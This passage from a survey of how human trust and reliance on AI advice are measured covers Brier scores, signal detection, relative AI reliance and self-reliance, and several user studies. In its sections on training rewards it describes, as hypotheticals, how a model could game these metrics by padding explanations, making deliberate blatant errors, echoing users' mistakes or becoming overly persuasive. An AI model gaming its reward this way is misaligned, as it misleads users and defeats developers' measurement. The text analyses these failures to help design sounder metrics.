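None of this requires a case-level label for every answer that a user sees. Suppose the AI is right in a share $a$ of cases of a certain type, and a person states the probability $p$ each time. Their expected Brier score is

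$$(p - a)^2 + a(1 - a).$$

The person's trust affects only the first part, so a developer who knows $a$ from testing can use $(p-a)^2$ as a penalty on each response without knowing whether that response was right. In the worked example, the average penalty is 0 for the 96/64 user, 0.0036 for the 90/70 user and 0.0256 for the 80/80 user. These penalties differ by the same amounts as the users' Brier scores.

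The saving has a drawback, because the penalty counts 96 per cent as the right level of trust even in the two type A answers that the AI gets wrong. Teaching people to doubt those two answers requires information about individual cases.

The accuracy figures also go out of date during training. Suppose training raises the AI's accuracy on type B from 64 to 80 per cent. A person who notices and raises their trust to 80 per cent is exactly right, but a developer still using the old figure would penalise them by 0.0256 on each of those cases. Training would then push the model to make people doubt answers that deserve more trust than before. Remeasuring accuracy periodically is fairly cheap with an answer key, provided the model never trains on the test questions. If experts have to do the grading, 2,500 new answers at every check would be expensive.

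The developer also needs to know $p$, the person's trust in each response. People rarely state a probability when they read a chatbot's answer, so someone has to ask for one or build a simulated listener to provide it.

### How a model could score well without helping

If a developer rewarded only overall calibration, the model could begin every answer with a statement that it is right about 80 per cent of the time. People who believed this would have perfectly calibrated trust but no idea which answers to check. Scoring trust by type would prevent this, but the model could still use one blanket statement for type A and another for type B. Those statements would help people who can't tell the types apart, but wouldn't help anyone distinguish between answers of the same type.

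A model could also bring people's trust to the right level by the wrong means. If people trusted it too little, it could pad its explanations, since longer explanations raise confidence even when the extra words contain no evidence. Lee and See cite studies in which photographs, cool colours and a balanced layout made people trust websites more. Cues like these could bring average trust into line with accuracy, but people would probably not notice when the system's ability changed, because their trust would not be based on it.

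The uncertainty term causes a worse problem. Zhu and Ebert say it has nothing to do with forecast quality, because it reflects only how variable the weather is, which forecasters can't change. But here the forecast is about whether the AI's own answer is right, and training can change that.

Suppose the model learned to answer every type B question with "perhaps", which counts as wrong, and to warn people that the answer was worthless. People would correctly state 96 per cent for type A and 0 for type B. The Brier score would improve from 0.1344 to 0.0192, and Murphy's resolution would rise from 0.0256 to 0.2304, but the AI would no longer help with half of the questions. Penalising only $(p-a)^2$ removes the gain from this trick, since an honest and capable model already scores zero, but doesn't penalise the trick itself. Any objective based on calibrated trust therefore needs a separate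 reward for correct answers. How the trust and correctness terms combine depends on the scoring rule used as a reward, which matters for the experiments that have trained models on a listener's belief.

The choice of groups can also inflate resolution. Siegert warns that Murphy's method works poorly when there are nearly as many distinct forecasts as cases. If a person states a slightly different probability for each of 100 answers, every group contains one answer, and the AI's accuracy in each group is either 0% or 100%. Resolution then reaches its maximum regardless of what the person knew. To prevent this, a developer would have to fix a small number of groups in advance and check the results on new cases.

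### Good trust and good decisions

Even if training taught a user to trust the AI correctly, at 96 per cent on type A questions and 64 per cent on type B, they would still need to compare those figures with their own accuracy to decide whether to follow it. The person in the worked example is right on 76 per cent of type B questions, so they would do better to keep their own answers, even though the AI is better than a coin toss. Someone with the same trust in the AI who was right only half the time should follow it.

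The decision therefore depends on self-confidence as well as trust, and self-confidence can also be wrong. Lee and See describe an experiment in which an automated system was based on the participants' own behaviour and performed exactly as well as they did. The participants still had more confidence in themselves than in the system, a mistake that calibrating their trust in it would not have corrected.

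The experiments by Steyvers and colleagues show that trust can become more accurate without improving decisions. On the multiple-choice questions, participants chose an answer after seeing the model's, and 82 per cent of the time they chose the same one. When the wording matched the model's confidence, participants were better at judging whether its answers were correct, but their own answers were no more accurate. They knew too little about the subjects to find a better answer when they doubted the model's. When they chose a different answer, they were right 33 per cent of the time, while the model was right on 39 per cent of those questions.

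Calibrated trust can still help outside an experiment, where someone who doubts an answer can look it up or ask an expert. The study did not measure that benefit. But a developer who trained a model to produce well-calibrated trust could not assume that people would make better decisions as a result.

Lee has since argued for a different goal. *Trusting Automation* (Chiou and Lee, 2023) reviews newer research and objects that the effort to calibrate trust has neglected how people and increasingly capable machines work together. Chiou and Lee want designers to support a process of trusting, in which the automation responds to the person and the two can resolve conflicting goals. They call this quality responsivity and think it may matter more for future systems than reliability and reliance. *Meaningful Control in Human-AI Systems*, a later paper by Chiou and a different Lee, adds that the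 older picture of a person supervising a machine that does a well-defined job fits capable AI less well.

The criticism fits chatbots well. A user can ask a chatbot to check its work or explain what it is unsure about, and the accuracy of the final answer may depend on that exchange. A single capability score measured before the conversation leaves this out. But responsivity is much harder to score. A developer can look up how often a model was right about type B questions, but has no answer key for how a disagreement between a user and a model about their goals should have ended.

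## Counting right advice accepted and wrong advice rejected

Because well-calibrated trust does not guarantee good decisions, many researchers measure the decisions themselves. The simplest convention looks only at what a person finally did and whether the advice was right. Casolin, Salim and Newell (2024), in *Evaluating the Influences of Explanation Style on Human-AI Reliance*, call this the traditional view of reliance. Two rates summarise the results:

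$$\text{acceptance rate} = \frac{\text{right advice accepted}}{\text{all right advice}}, \qquad \text{rejection rate} = \frac{\text{wrong advice rejected}}{\text{all wrong advice}}.$$

In the worked example, the AI gives 80 right answers and 20 wrong ones. The person accepts 68 of the right answers, including 56 they had already reached alone and 12 they switched to, so the acceptance rate is 85 per cent. They reject 10 of the wrong answers, so the rejection rate is 50 per cent.

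These rates measure how well the person tells right answers from wrong ones, which the total amount of reliance does not. The person accepts 78 answers in all and finishes with 78 right answers. Someone who accepted 78 answers at random would, on average, accept 78 per cent of the right ones, reject 22 per cent of the wrong ones, and finish with about 67 right answers.

A researcher needs to measure both how often people accept right advice and how often they reject wrong advice, since a person who rejected everything would score perfectly on the second measure. However, Raees and Papangelis reviewed 22 experiments and found that 13 measured over-reliance and only 8 measured under-reliance.

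### Sensitivity and willingness to accept

People can differ in how well they tell good advice from bad and in how willing they are to accept advice in general. Signal detection theory, a standard model of judgement under uncertainty, separates the two. It assumes that each piece of advice gives a person an impression of how sound it is, and that right advice tends to give a better impression than wrong advice. The person accepts the advice if the impression is above a threshold, called the criterion.

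The usual version assumes that impressions of right and wrong answers follow two bell curves of equal width. Sensitivity, written $d'$, is the distance between their centres in standard deviations. If $z(p)$ is the point on a standard bell curve with a share $p$ of the area below it, then in the worked example

$$d' = z(\text{right advice accepted}) - z(\text{wrong advice accepted}) = z(0.85) - z(0.50) \approx 1.04.$$

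A person who accepted answers at random would have a $d'$ of zero. If a model sounded more confident in every answer, people would accept more right answers and more wrong ones. Their criterion would fall, but their sensitivity would stay the same. To raise sensitivity, the model would have to make its right answers look better relative to its wrong ones.

The best criterion depends on how often the AI is right. If accepting a wrong answer is as bad as rejecting a right one, people should accept any answer that is more likely right than wrong. The AI in the example is right four times as often as it is wrong, so the person should reject an answer only if the impression it leaves is more than four times as likely to come from a wrong answer as from a right one. The table shows what would happen if the person kept the same sensitivity but used a different criterion.

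| | Right advice accepted | Wrong advice rejected | Average of the two rates | Final right answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The person in the example | 85% | 50% | 67.5% | 78 |
| Best criterion for right answers | 97% | 21% | 59% | 81.6 |
| Best criterion for the average of the rates | 70% | 70% | 70% | 70 |
| Copying the AI every time | 100% | 0% | 50% | 80 |

The person accepts half of the wrong advice, yet is still too sceptical. With the best criterion, they would accept six more wrong answers but reject about nine fewer right ones. They would also do slightly better than the AI alone, though the exact figure depends on the assumption about bell curves. *Benchmarking Automation-Aided Signal Detection* cites earlier evidence that people often make this mistake, disregarding imperfect aids even when the advice might help.

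The third row shows the risk of combining the rates into one score. A developer who trained a model to maximise their plain average would make this person so suspicious that they ended with 70 right answers, the same number as without any advice.

### Soldiers with an imperfect aid

In a 2009 study of combat identification, Wang, Jamieson and Hollands compared people's criterion with the best one. *Combat Identification (15au)*, a Canadian defence research report by Bryant (2009), describes the equipment and the method. A device on the soldier's gun sends a laser signal, and a transponder on a friendly soldier's helmet replies. If there is no reply, the person may be an enemy, a neutral or a friend whose transponder isn't working.

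A soldier should be more ready to shoot at a silent target when the system is more reliable. Suppose half of the people a soldier meets are enemies and the rest are friends. Among the silent targets, enemies outnumber friends by ten to one if one in ten of the friends' transponders fails, but by only two to one if half of them fail.

The researchers calculated sensitivity and criterion from how often participants shot enemies and how often they shot friends. They could also calculate the best criterion for each condition because they had set the proportion of enemies and the payoffs. The difference between a participant's criterion and the best one showed whether the participant relied on the aid too much or too little. The "signal" is an enemy in this design but a right answer from the AI in the worked example, so the two values of $d'$ measure different abilities.

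Participants who believed the aid was reliable tended to trust it, and those who trusted it tended to rely on it. But they struggled to estimate its reliability, and their estimates did not correlate strongly with how much they relied on it. When the researchers told them the true reliability, their trust and reliance became appropriate. We would expect this if people can adjust their criterion but lack the information to do so.

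A later experiment in the same project tested ways to display reliability. Bryant reports that sensitivity improved when a graphic faded as reliability fell, and that reliance was more appropriate when a single display showed both the identification and the reliability.

### What experiments on AI advice have measured

Raees and Papangelis selected their 22 studies from 729 search results. They excluded experiments that measured only accuracy, agreement with the AI or changes of mind, because none of these shows whether people relied on the right advice. Ten of the 22 simply score the final answer against the advice. Another ten use relative AI reliance and relative self-reliance, which count only cases where the person first disagreed with the AI. The other two use a measure of "technology dominance".

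The participants were novices in 20 of the studies, and seven studies simulated the AI instead of using a working system. The tasks included judging hotel reviews, identifying birds and solving mazes. Rates from such experiments may not apply to professionals, partly because paid participants have little to lose by accepting a bad answer.

Stakes seem to matter. Casolin and colleagues describe five studies in which Vasconcelos and colleagues tested whether people weigh the effort of checking an answer against the benefit of getting it right. Explanations reduced over-reliance when they were easy to understand, and people used them more when good performance earned a larger reward.

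Other attempts to improve reliance have had mixed results. The methods that helped, according to Raees and Papangelis, include second opinions and designs that make people think before accepting advice. Highlighting the features behind a prediction, showing similar examples and displaying the AI's uncertainty generally had no effect. In an experiment with 274 participants, Casolin and colleagues found that no style of explanation improved reliance compared with advice alone. Participants relied more on wrong advice when explanations included examples, even though these explanations seemed to make the AI's predictions easier to interpret.

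### Agreement by coincidence

The main objection to the two rates is that they also count answers the person would have given without the advice. Raees and Papangelis credit this objection to Schemmer and colleagues. In the worked example, the person's answers already match 56 of the AI's 80 right answers and differ from 14 of its 20 wrong ones before the person sees any advice. Both rates would therefore be 70 per cent even if the person never saw the advice. Seeing it raises the acceptance rate to 85 per cent and lowers the rejection rate to 50 per cent.

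Sensitivity barely changes: it would be 1.05 with the envelope sealed and is 1.04 with the advice visible. The person's apparent ability to tell good advice from bad could come entirely from what they already knew about the questions. That knowledge is a good basis for judging advice, but a researcher who saw only the final answers might attribute the ability to the AI's explanations.

The choice of questions can inflate the rates in the same way. If the researcher added 100 easy questions that both the person and the AI answered correctly, the acceptance rate would rise from 85 to 93 per cent and $d'$ from 1.04 to 1.50, even though the person would be no better at judging disputed advice.

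A control group that answers the same questions without advice would show how much agreement to expect by coincidence, but only on average. To find out case by case, the researcher has to ask each person for an answer before showing them the advice.

### The eight outcomes and technology dominance

Raees and Papangelis tabulate the eight combinations of initial answer, advice and final answer, as do Casolin and colleagues. Both papers use the names that Cabitza and colleagues gave the combinations in 2023. The table here adds a last column with the counts from the worked example.

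| Initial answer | Advice | Final answer | Simple convention | Cabitza and colleagues' name | Cases |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong | Wrong | Wrong | Over-reliance | Detrimental reliance | 6 |
| Wrong | Wrong | Right | Appropriate | Beneficial under-reliance | 0 |
| Wrong | Right | Wrong | Under-reliance | Detrimental self-reliance | 12 |
| Wrong | Right | Right | Appropriate | Beneficial over-reliance | 12 |
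| Right | Wrong | Wrong | Over-reliance | Detrimental over-reliance | 4 |
| Right | Wrong | Right | Appropriate | Beneficial self-reliance | 10 |
| Right | Right | Wrong | Under-reliance | Detrimental under-reliance | 0 |
| Right | Right | Right | Appropriate | Beneficial reliance | 56 |

In these names, "beneficial" or "detrimental" indicates whether the final answer was right, and the rest describes what the person did. "Over-reliance" here means switching from one's own answer to the AI's, so it can be beneficial. This is confusing because elsewhere the word means following wrong advice.

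Cabitza and colleagues wanted to know how strongly a technology pulls people towards its own answers, for better or worse. They call this dominance and measure it with two odds ratios. If $N$ is the total number of cases, the formulas that Casolin and colleagues give come to the following in the worked example:

$$\text{automation bias} = \frac{4}{N-4}\cdot\frac{N-10}{10} = \frac{4}{96}\cdot\frac{90}{10} = 0.375,$$

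$$\text{detrimental algorithmic aversion} = \frac{12}{N-12}\cdot\frac{N-12}{12} = \frac{12}{88}\cdot\frac{88}{12} = 1.$$

The first divides the number of right answers that the person gave up after wrong advice (4) by the number they kept (10). A value above 1 would mean that they gave up right answers more often than they kept them. The second divides the number of wrong answers that the person kept despite right advice (12) by the number they corrected (12). A value below 1 would mean that they usually corrected their wrong answers, but here they did so half the time.

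These ratios are much less sensitive to coincidence. The 100 extra easy questions would raise automation bias only from 0.375 to 0.388 and leave the other ratio at 1. When Cabitza and colleagues applied the measure to four of their earlier studies, they found that AI advice with explanations led people towards wrong answers more than advice without explanations.

The eight outcomes also reveal an inconsistency in how researchers use the word "over-reliance". The main text of Raees and Papangelis describes the simple convention, but the formula in their appendix counts only right answers that people gave up after wrong advice and divides by the number of initial disagreements. The two definitions give very different results for the worked example:

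| | Over-reliance | Under-reliance |
|---|---|---|
| Simple convention | 10 of 20 (50%) | 12 of 80 (15%) |
| Appendix formulas | 4 of 38 (11%) | 12 of 38 (32%) |

The person's main problem is accepting too much advice under the first definition and too little under the second. Both calculations are valid, but percentages from two experiments are comparable only if their denominators are defined the same way.

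### Labels and costs

Calculating the two simple rates requires a label for whether each piece of advice was right, but not the person's answer before seeing the advice. A developer could therefore apply them to ordinary use, where people see the AI's answer straight away, as long as there is a record of whether they acted on it. Four of the 22 studies included a one-step design of this kind.

The rejection rate is hard to measure when the AI is accurate, because there are few wrong answers to reject. In a sample of 100 labelled answers, the AI in the example would make only 20 mistakes, and a measured rejection rate of 50 per cent would be compatible with a true rate from about 28 to 72 per cent. If the AI were right 98 per cent of the time, researchers would need to label about 5,000 answers to collect 100 wrong ones. They can add mistakes on purpose, but participants would then be using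 a less accurate AI than the real one and might reasonably become more suspicious of it.

Labels are also harder to define for chatbots than for yes/no questions. Raees and Papangelis note that researchers have mostly used these measures where there is a fixed right answer and people either accept or reject the advice. A chatbot user may instead keep three paragraphs of a reply and rewrite the fourth. Even answers to multiple-choice questions can be mislabeled. If a person rejects the AI's wrong answer and picks a different wrong one, the table of eight outcomes would still count that as over-reliance.

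These counts are useful for training because each response gets its own score. The developer could reward the model whenever a person accepts a right answer or rejects a wrong one. But the reward for a rejected wrong answer has to be smaller than the reward for an accepted right one, or the model could do just as well by writing obvious nonsense.

The size of the rewards should also reflect what each mistake costs. If $p$ is the chance that an answer is right, given the impression it leaves, a person should accept it when

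$$\frac{p}{1-p} > \frac{\text{cost of accepting wrong advice}}{\text{cost of rejecting right advice}}.$$

The person in the example is too sceptical if accepting a wrong answer is as bad as rejecting a right one. Their criterion is right if accepting a wrong answer is about 2.3 times as bad, and they are too trusting if it is worse than that. If it is four times as bad, the best policy is the one in the earlier table that accepts 70 per cent of right advice and rejects 70 per cent of wrong advice. A researcher who averages the two rates for this AI is therefore assuming, perhaps unknowingly, that over-reliance is four times as bad as under-reliance.

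A single ratio may still be too crude. Accepting a wrong "no tumour" does different harm from accepting a wrong "tumour", though both count as accepting wrong advice, so the developer would need a separate weight for each kind of answer the AI can give.

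## Relative AI reliance and relative self-reliance

Once researchers have recorded people's initial answers, they can exclude agreement by coincidence from the measure. Schemmer and colleagues do this with the two ratios that ten of the experiments reviewed by Raees and Papangelis used.

### From eight outcomes to two ratios

Schemmer and colleagues leave out the four outcomes in which the AI's answer matches the person's initial answer. If the person keeps that answer, it is unclear whether they relied on the AI's judgement or their own. If they change it, they have followed neither judgement. For example, when both are wrong at first and the person then finds the right answer, Schemmer and colleagues call this collaboration, not reliance.

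The other four outcomes form two pairs. In the first pair, the person was wrong and the AI right, so the person should switch. Relative AI reliance (RAIR) is the share of these cases in which they did. In the second pair, the person was right and the AI wrong, so the person should keep their answer. Relative self-reliance (RSR) is the share in which they did. In the worked example,

$$\text{RAIR} = \frac{\text{switched to the right answer}}{\text{person first wrong, AI right}} = \frac{12}{24} = 0.50,$$

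$$\text{RSR} = \frac{\text{kept the right answer}}{\text{person first right, AI wrong}} = \frac{10}{14} \approx 0.71.$$

Adding 100 easy questions that both the person and the AI answer correctly raises the simple acceptance rate from 85 to 93 per cent but does not change relative AI reliance or relative self-reliance.

Neither ratio means much without the other. Someone who never changes their mind has an RSR of 1 and a RAIR of 0, and someone who always copies the AI has the reverse. A person who can't tell good advice from bad, and switches in 30 per cent of all disagreements, will on average have a RAIR of 0.3 and an RSR of 0.7. For anyone like this, the two ratios add up to 1 on average, however often they switch. The ratios for the person in the example add up to 1.21, because that person switches in 50 per cent of the cases where the AI is right and 29 per cent of those where it is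 wrong. The difference of 21 percentage points is a rough measure of how well they judge disputed advice.

A perfect score is 1 on both ratios. Schemmer and colleagues doubt that anyone will reach it in practice, because some of an AI's errors have no pattern that a person could detect. Guo and colleagues' main objection to the ratios is that they lower people's scores for missing errors that nobody could have spotted.

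### What counts as appropriate

The ratios describe how a person relied on the AI, but they don't include a threshold for appropriate reliance. *Should I Follow AI-based Advice?* (Schemmer, Hemmer and colleagues, 2022) called reliance appropriate if both ratios were above one half, the value it used for random decisions. In the 2023 paper, Schemmer and colleagues replaced this rule with a requirement of complementary performance.

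The person in the example fails the newer test because they finish with 78 right answers, while the AI alone gets 80. They are borderline on the older test, with an RSR above one half and a RAIR of exactly one half. If they had accepted one more right answer from the AI, they would have passed the older test but still failed the newer one.

The older test checks whether people judge the advice better than chance, while the newer one checks whether involving both the human and the AI was worthwhile. The newer test gives a single yes or no for a whole set of cases. Schemmer and colleagues acknowledge that other goals, such as meeting legal or ethical requirements, could require different levels of the two ratios.

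### The hotel-review experiment

To try out the ratios, Schemmer and colleagues recruited 200 people online and analysed the results of 199. Each person judged whether each of 16 hotel reviews was genuine or fake, first alone and then after seeing the AI's verdict. For about half of the participants, the display also highlighted the words that had most influenced the AI. Participants earned a bonus for each correct decision, but the researchers didn't tell them how accurate the AI was.

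The AI was right on 86 per cent of reviews overall. If the researchers had picked 16 reviews at random for each person, each would have seen only about two AI mistakes, too few to measure relative self-reliance (RSR). They therefore chose eight reviews that the AI got right and eight that it got wrong.

| | AI's verdict only | Verdict with highlighted words |
|---|---|---|
| RAIR | 29.59% | 38.87% |
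| RSR | 71.87% | 69.45% |
| Rated trust (out of 7) | 4.45 | 4.40 |
| Accuracy before advice | 55.50% | 53.85% |
| Accuracy after advice | 53.94% | 56.30% |

The explanations raised RAIR by about nine points, which was borderline statistically significant (p = 0.05). RSR fell slightly, but this could easily be due to chance (p = 0.54). Schemmer and colleagues conclude that explanations reduced under-reliance without simply making people follow more advice, which would also have lowered RSR.

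They also take the high RSR as a sign that participants could recognise wrong advice. The figures for the group without explanations give this little support. Those participants switched to the AI's answer in 29.6 per cent of the cases where it was right and they were wrong, and in 28.1 per cent of the cases where it was wrong and they were right. Their RSR was high because they kept most of their initial answers, whether right or wrong. With explanations, the two rates were 38.9 and 30.6 per cent, which suggests a slight ability to tell right advice from wrong.

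Ratings of trust hardly differed between the groups, so a researcher who relied on a questionnaire would have missed the effect. Participants who trusted the AI more had a higher RAIR and a lower RSR, although both relationships were weak. Trust may make people more willing to follow advice of any quality, which would explain this pattern. If so, a developer who maximised trust would improve RAIR but worsen RSR.

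Neither group achieved complementary performance. The AI was right on only half of the chosen reviews, so the groups had to beat the accuracy of the unaided participants, and advice did not raise accuracy significantly above that level. Judging the advice was also hard, because people do only slightly better than chance at spotting fake reviews.

### From the ratios to right answers

If people keep every answer that the AI agrees with, the two ratios determine the final score. In the worked example,

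$$\text{right answers} = 56 + 24 \times \text{RAIR} + 14 \times \text{RSR}.$$

The 56 are the cases where both were right from the start. The table shows the formula's results for several ways of handling the 38 disagreements.

| | RAIR | RSR | Right answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always keep the initial answer | 0 | 1 | 70 |
| Toss a coin at each disagreement | 0.50 | 0.50 | 75 (on average) |
| The person in the example | 0.50 | 0.71 | 78 |
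| Always take the AI's answer | 1 | 0 | 80 |
| Take the AI's answer on type A only | 0.75 | 0.86 | 86 |
| Choose correctly every time | 1 | 1 | 94 |

Someone who always copies the AI gets more questions right than the person in the example, who shows some judgement. The AI is right in 24 of the disagreements and the person in only 14, so an increase in RAIR adds more correct answers than an equal increase in RSR. A researcher who averaged the two ratios would still rank the person (0.61) above the copier (0.50).

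Schemmer and colleagues give a condition for beating the AI. The right answers that the person saves by resisting wrong advice must outnumber those they lose by resisting right advice:

$$14 \times \text{RSR} > 24 \times (1 - \text{RAIR}).$$

Here the person gets 10 answers right that the AI got wrong, but gets 12 wrong that the AI got right. With the same RAIR, they would have to keep at least 13 of the 14 right answers they started with when the AI was wrong to beat the AI.

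The same ratios can therefore be good enough with one AI and poor with another. Suppose the participants who saw explanations in the hotel-review experiment had used the AI at its normal accuracy of 86 per cent. If they switched at the same rates, and their errors were unrelated to the AI's, they would have been right about 67 per cent of the time, compared with 86 per cent if they had always copied the AI. The researchers chose reviews on which the AI was wrong half the time. This gave them enough cases to measure RSR, but it also removed most of the loss of accuracy that a low RAIR would normally cause.

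Schoeffer, Jakubik and colleagues (2025), in *AI Reliance and Decision Quality*, examine the link between reliance and accuracy for decisions in which people see the AI's answer straight away. They separate the quantity of reliance, meaning how much advice people accept, from its quality, meaning how well they choose which advice to accept. If people accept a share $A$ of yes/no answers without being able to tell right from wrong, and the AI's accuracy is $a$, their expected accuracy is

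$$A\,a + (1 - A)(1 - a).$$

Accuracy rises with $A$ whenever the AI is right more than half the time. Any change that makes people accept more advice will then raise accuracy, even if their judgement does not improve.

Equal accuracy can also hide opposite behaviour. If an AI answers 70 of 100 questions correctly, one group might accept only 30 of its answers, all correct, and reject the other 70, including all 30 wrong ones. Another group might accept 90 answers and reject ten correct ones. Both groups finish with 60 correct answers, but the first needs encouragement to accept more advice, while the second accepted every wrong answer and rejected only correct ones.

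Schoeffer and colleagues measure quality by where a person's score lies between the worst and best scores possible for the amount of advice they accept. The person in the worked example accepts 78 answers, so they could have got anywhere from 58 to 98 right. They got 78 right, which is halfway, so their quality is 0.5. Accepting 78 answers at random would give a quality of about 0.22. This calculation doesn't require an initial answer, so it includes the coincidental agreement that the two ratios leave out.

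An experiment reported in *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026) shows why the distinction matters. The AI was right in 75 per cent of cases, so participants who always followed it would have handled 75 per cent of its advice correctly. Participants saw the advice in one of four forms, with more or less detail and explanation, and the share they handled correctly rose from 61.8 per cent with the plainest form to 66.9 per cent with the fullest. The groups differed in how often they followed the AI but not in how well they told right advice from wrong, so the increase doesn't show better judgement.

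Luck can also affect the newer test of appropriate reliance. Suppose an AI is right on seven of ten questions, and a person accepts seven of its answers at random. Schoeffer and colleagues calculate that this person will beat the AI 18 per cent of the time. A small experiment can therefore show complementary performance among people who cannot judge the advice.

### Self-assessment and logic puzzles

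He, Kuiper and Gadiraju (2023), in *Knowing About Knowing*, used the ratios to study people who overrate themselves. Their 249 participants answered logic questions with four answer options, before and after seeing an AI's advice. The questions came in two batches of six, and the AI was right on four in each. After each batch, participants estimated how many they had got right. The researchers grouped them by the accuracy of their first estimate.

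| First-batch results | Underestimated their score | Estimated it correctly | Overestimated it |
|---|---|---|---|
| RAIR | 0.65 | 0.58 | 0.27 |
| RSR | 0.67 | 0.41 | 0.27 |
| Final accuracy | 72% | 61% | 45% |

People who overestimated their scores switched to the AI's answer in 32 per cent of disagreements, compared with 50 and 53 per cent in the other two groups. He and colleagues conclude that overestimating one's own ability leads to under-reliance. However, part of the pattern comes from the grouping, because people who happen to do badly on six questions are more likely to have overestimated their score, and those who happen to do well are more likely to have underestimated it.

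The same problem affects the study's test of a tutorial, which some participants took between the batches and which explained their mistakes. Both ratios rose among those who had overestimated themselves, but the gains did not meet the study's corrected threshold for significance. Among those who had underestimated themselves, RAIR fell from 0.68 to 0.45 and RSR from 0.72 to 0.30. He and colleagues suggest that the tutorial may have made this second group feel superior to the AI. But people who score unusually well or badly on a short test tend to score closer to the average on the next one, with or without a tutorial. The researchers found no significant difference in the second batch between all participants who took the tutorial and all who did not.

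RSR is also very coarse here. The AI was wrong on only two questions per batch, so a participant's RSR could only be 0, 0.5 or 1. Participants who initially got both wrong had no RSR, because the ratio would be zero divided by zero. Across the two batches, participants' final accuracy averaged 56.9 per cent, below the AI's 66.7 per cent.

### Physicians and citations

In *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance*, Chanda, Wies and colleagues (2026) applied the ratios to professionals. They built an assistant called CORA, which answers questions about skin disease and cites passages from guidelines and textbooks. Each of 46 physicians answered 16 multiple-choice questions alone, then saw CORA's answer and sources, judged whether each source supported the answer, and answered again.

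The physicians' accuracy rose from 70.8 to 82.6 per cent over the 736 decisions. RAIR was 64.3 per cent (110 of 171) and RSR was 64.6 per cent (31 of 48). Both are above one half, so Chanda and colleagues place the physicians in the region of appropriate reliance, as the 2022 test defines it. The physicians fail the 2023 test because they did not exceed CORA's own accuracy. The published counts imply that CORA was right in 644 cases (87.5 per cent), while the physicians finished with 608 right answers.

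The counts also provide a check on the accuracy formula. The physician's first answer and CORA's answer were both right in 473 cases, so the formula predicts 473 + 110 + 31 = 614 right final answers. The actual total is six lower, which means physicians gave up a right answer six times after CORA had agreed with it. The assumption that people keep an answer when the AI agrees with it is not quite true, but here it makes the formula overestimate accuracy by less than one percentage point.

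The results were very different depending on whether the physician thought that at least one source supported CORA's answer.

| | RAIR | RSR |
|---|---|---|
| At least one source judged supportive | 93 of 121 (77%) | 8 of 23 (35%) |
| No source judged supportive | 17 of 50 (34%) | 23 of 25 (92%) |

When a source seemed to support a wrong answer, physicians gave up their own correct answer in 15 of 23 cases. Chanda and colleagues regard this as a safety risk, because a citation on the right topic can make an answer look verified when it isn't.

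These physicians still followed CORA too little, though, if only the number of right answers matters. In the 144 disagreements with an apparently supportive source, they finished with 101 right answers, and always following CORA would have given 121. A low RSR can be acceptable when the cue physicians follow is usually correct. Whether it is acceptable in dermatology depends on how much worse it is to abandon a right diagnosis because of CORA's advice than to miss a correction.

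The evidence on RSR rests on only 48 decisions. The study did not experimentally vary the quality of the citations, so other differences between the questions may explain part of the contrast. It also had no group that took a second look without CORA, and a second look alone might have raised accuracy.

### Self-reliance as a reward

None of these studies trained a model on the ratios. The worked example can still show, by argument rather than experiment, what such training would encourage.

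Suppose a developer wants to stop an AI from talking people out of right answers, and rewards it for a high RSR. In the example, the person catches 10 of the AI's errors. If the AI learned to answer those 10 questions correctly, its accuracy would rise from 80 to 90, and the person would still finish with 78 right answers. But the only remaining cases in which the person was right and the AI wrong would be the four where the person gave way. RSR would therefore fall from 0.71 to 0, which would penalize the AI for correcting its mistakes.

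RSR could also rise if the AI got worse. Suppose the AI gave blatantly wrong answers to 10 questions that both it and the person had answered correctly, and the person rejected every one. RSR would rise to 20 out of 24, or 0.83. The AI's accuracy would fall to 70, and the person would again finish with 78.

Adding RAIR to the reward would not solve the problem. On 12 questions, the AI is right but fails to persuade the person. If the AI instead repeated the person's wrong answers, those questions would drop out of the calculation and RAIR would rise to 1.

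| | AI's right answers | RAIR | RSR | Person's final right answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original AI | 80 | 0.50 | 0.71 | 78 |
| Corrects the 10 errors the person caught | 90 | 0.50 | 0 | 78 |
| Adds 10 blatant errors | 70 | 0.50 | 0.83 | 78 |
| Adds 10 blatant errors and repeats 12 of the person's mistakes | 58 | 1 | 0.83 | 78 |

The test of complementary performance has the same weakness. With the original AI, the person's score of 78 is below the threshold of 80. If the AI makes 10 more errors, all blatant, the threshold drops to 70 and the same score passes. The 2023 definition then counts the person's reliance as appropriate because the AI got worse.

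*Biased Minds Meet Biased AI* (von Felten, Schöning and colleagues, 2025) suggests that a worse AI can raise RSR in practice too. In its experiment, 46 people decided from a list of symptoms whether fictitious patients had a cold, influenza or dengue fever, with advice from two AI models. One model was trained on equal numbers of cases of each disease. The other was trained mostly on dengue cases, so it diagnosed dengue far too often. The instructions described dengue as very rare in Europe. The first model was right in 81.9 per cent of test cases and the second in 73.2 per cent, but participants saw equal numbers of right and wrong answers from each model, as in the hotel-review experiment.

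Average RSR was 0.75 with the biased model and 0.58 with the balanced one, so a developer who rewarded RSR alone would have chosen the biased model. RAIR was 0.12 with the biased model and 0.55 with the balanced one. Von Felten and colleagues suggest that some participants noticed the bias and stopped following the model's advice, even when it was right. A reward that weighted both ratios equally would have favoured the balanced model, so RAIR offers some protection against errors that damage a model's general credibility. It would not protect against a model that made blatant errors on some questions and stayed persuasive on the rest.

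Discouraging people from following any advice is an even simpler way to raise RSR. *Measuring Human Resilience to Unreliable AI Assistance* (2026) points out that a user who strongly resists an AI may avoid bad advice but also miss useful corrections.

The developer could avoid all of these problems by instead rewarding the AI for the number of final answers the person gets right. That score stays at 78 in every row of the table above, so the AI gains nothing by adding errors. It also gains nothing by correcting errors that the person already catches, although fewer errors would save the person time. Because the AI in the example is more accurate than the person, it could raise the score from 78 to 80 by becoming so persuasive that the person always accepts its answers. It could raise the score to 86 by helping the person see that its type B answers are weaker, but the developer could not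 tell from the reward which of the two the AI had learned.

### The missing initial answer

Calculating either ratio requires knowing, for each case, whether the AI's advice was correct and whether the person's answer before seeing it was correct. One answer key can score both the advice and the initial answer, but ordinary chat leaves no record of the initial answer.

A developer could ask users to answer before they see the AI's advice, but this may change the behaviour that the ratios are meant to measure. Schemmer and colleagues acknowledge that people who have worked through a question may stick with their first answer, and that this could explain the low RAIR in their experiment. Schoeffer and colleagues reanalysed a 2022 image-classification study by Tejeda and colleagues that compared people who answered first with people who saw the AI's advice straight away. Those who answered first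 followed the AI less often, and their final answers were less accurate.

Another option is to compare people who see the advice immediately with a control group who never see it. In the worked example, the control group's acceptance and rejection rates would both be 70 per cent, against 85 and 50 per cent with advice. If the groups are alike and people keep answers that the AI agrees with, then

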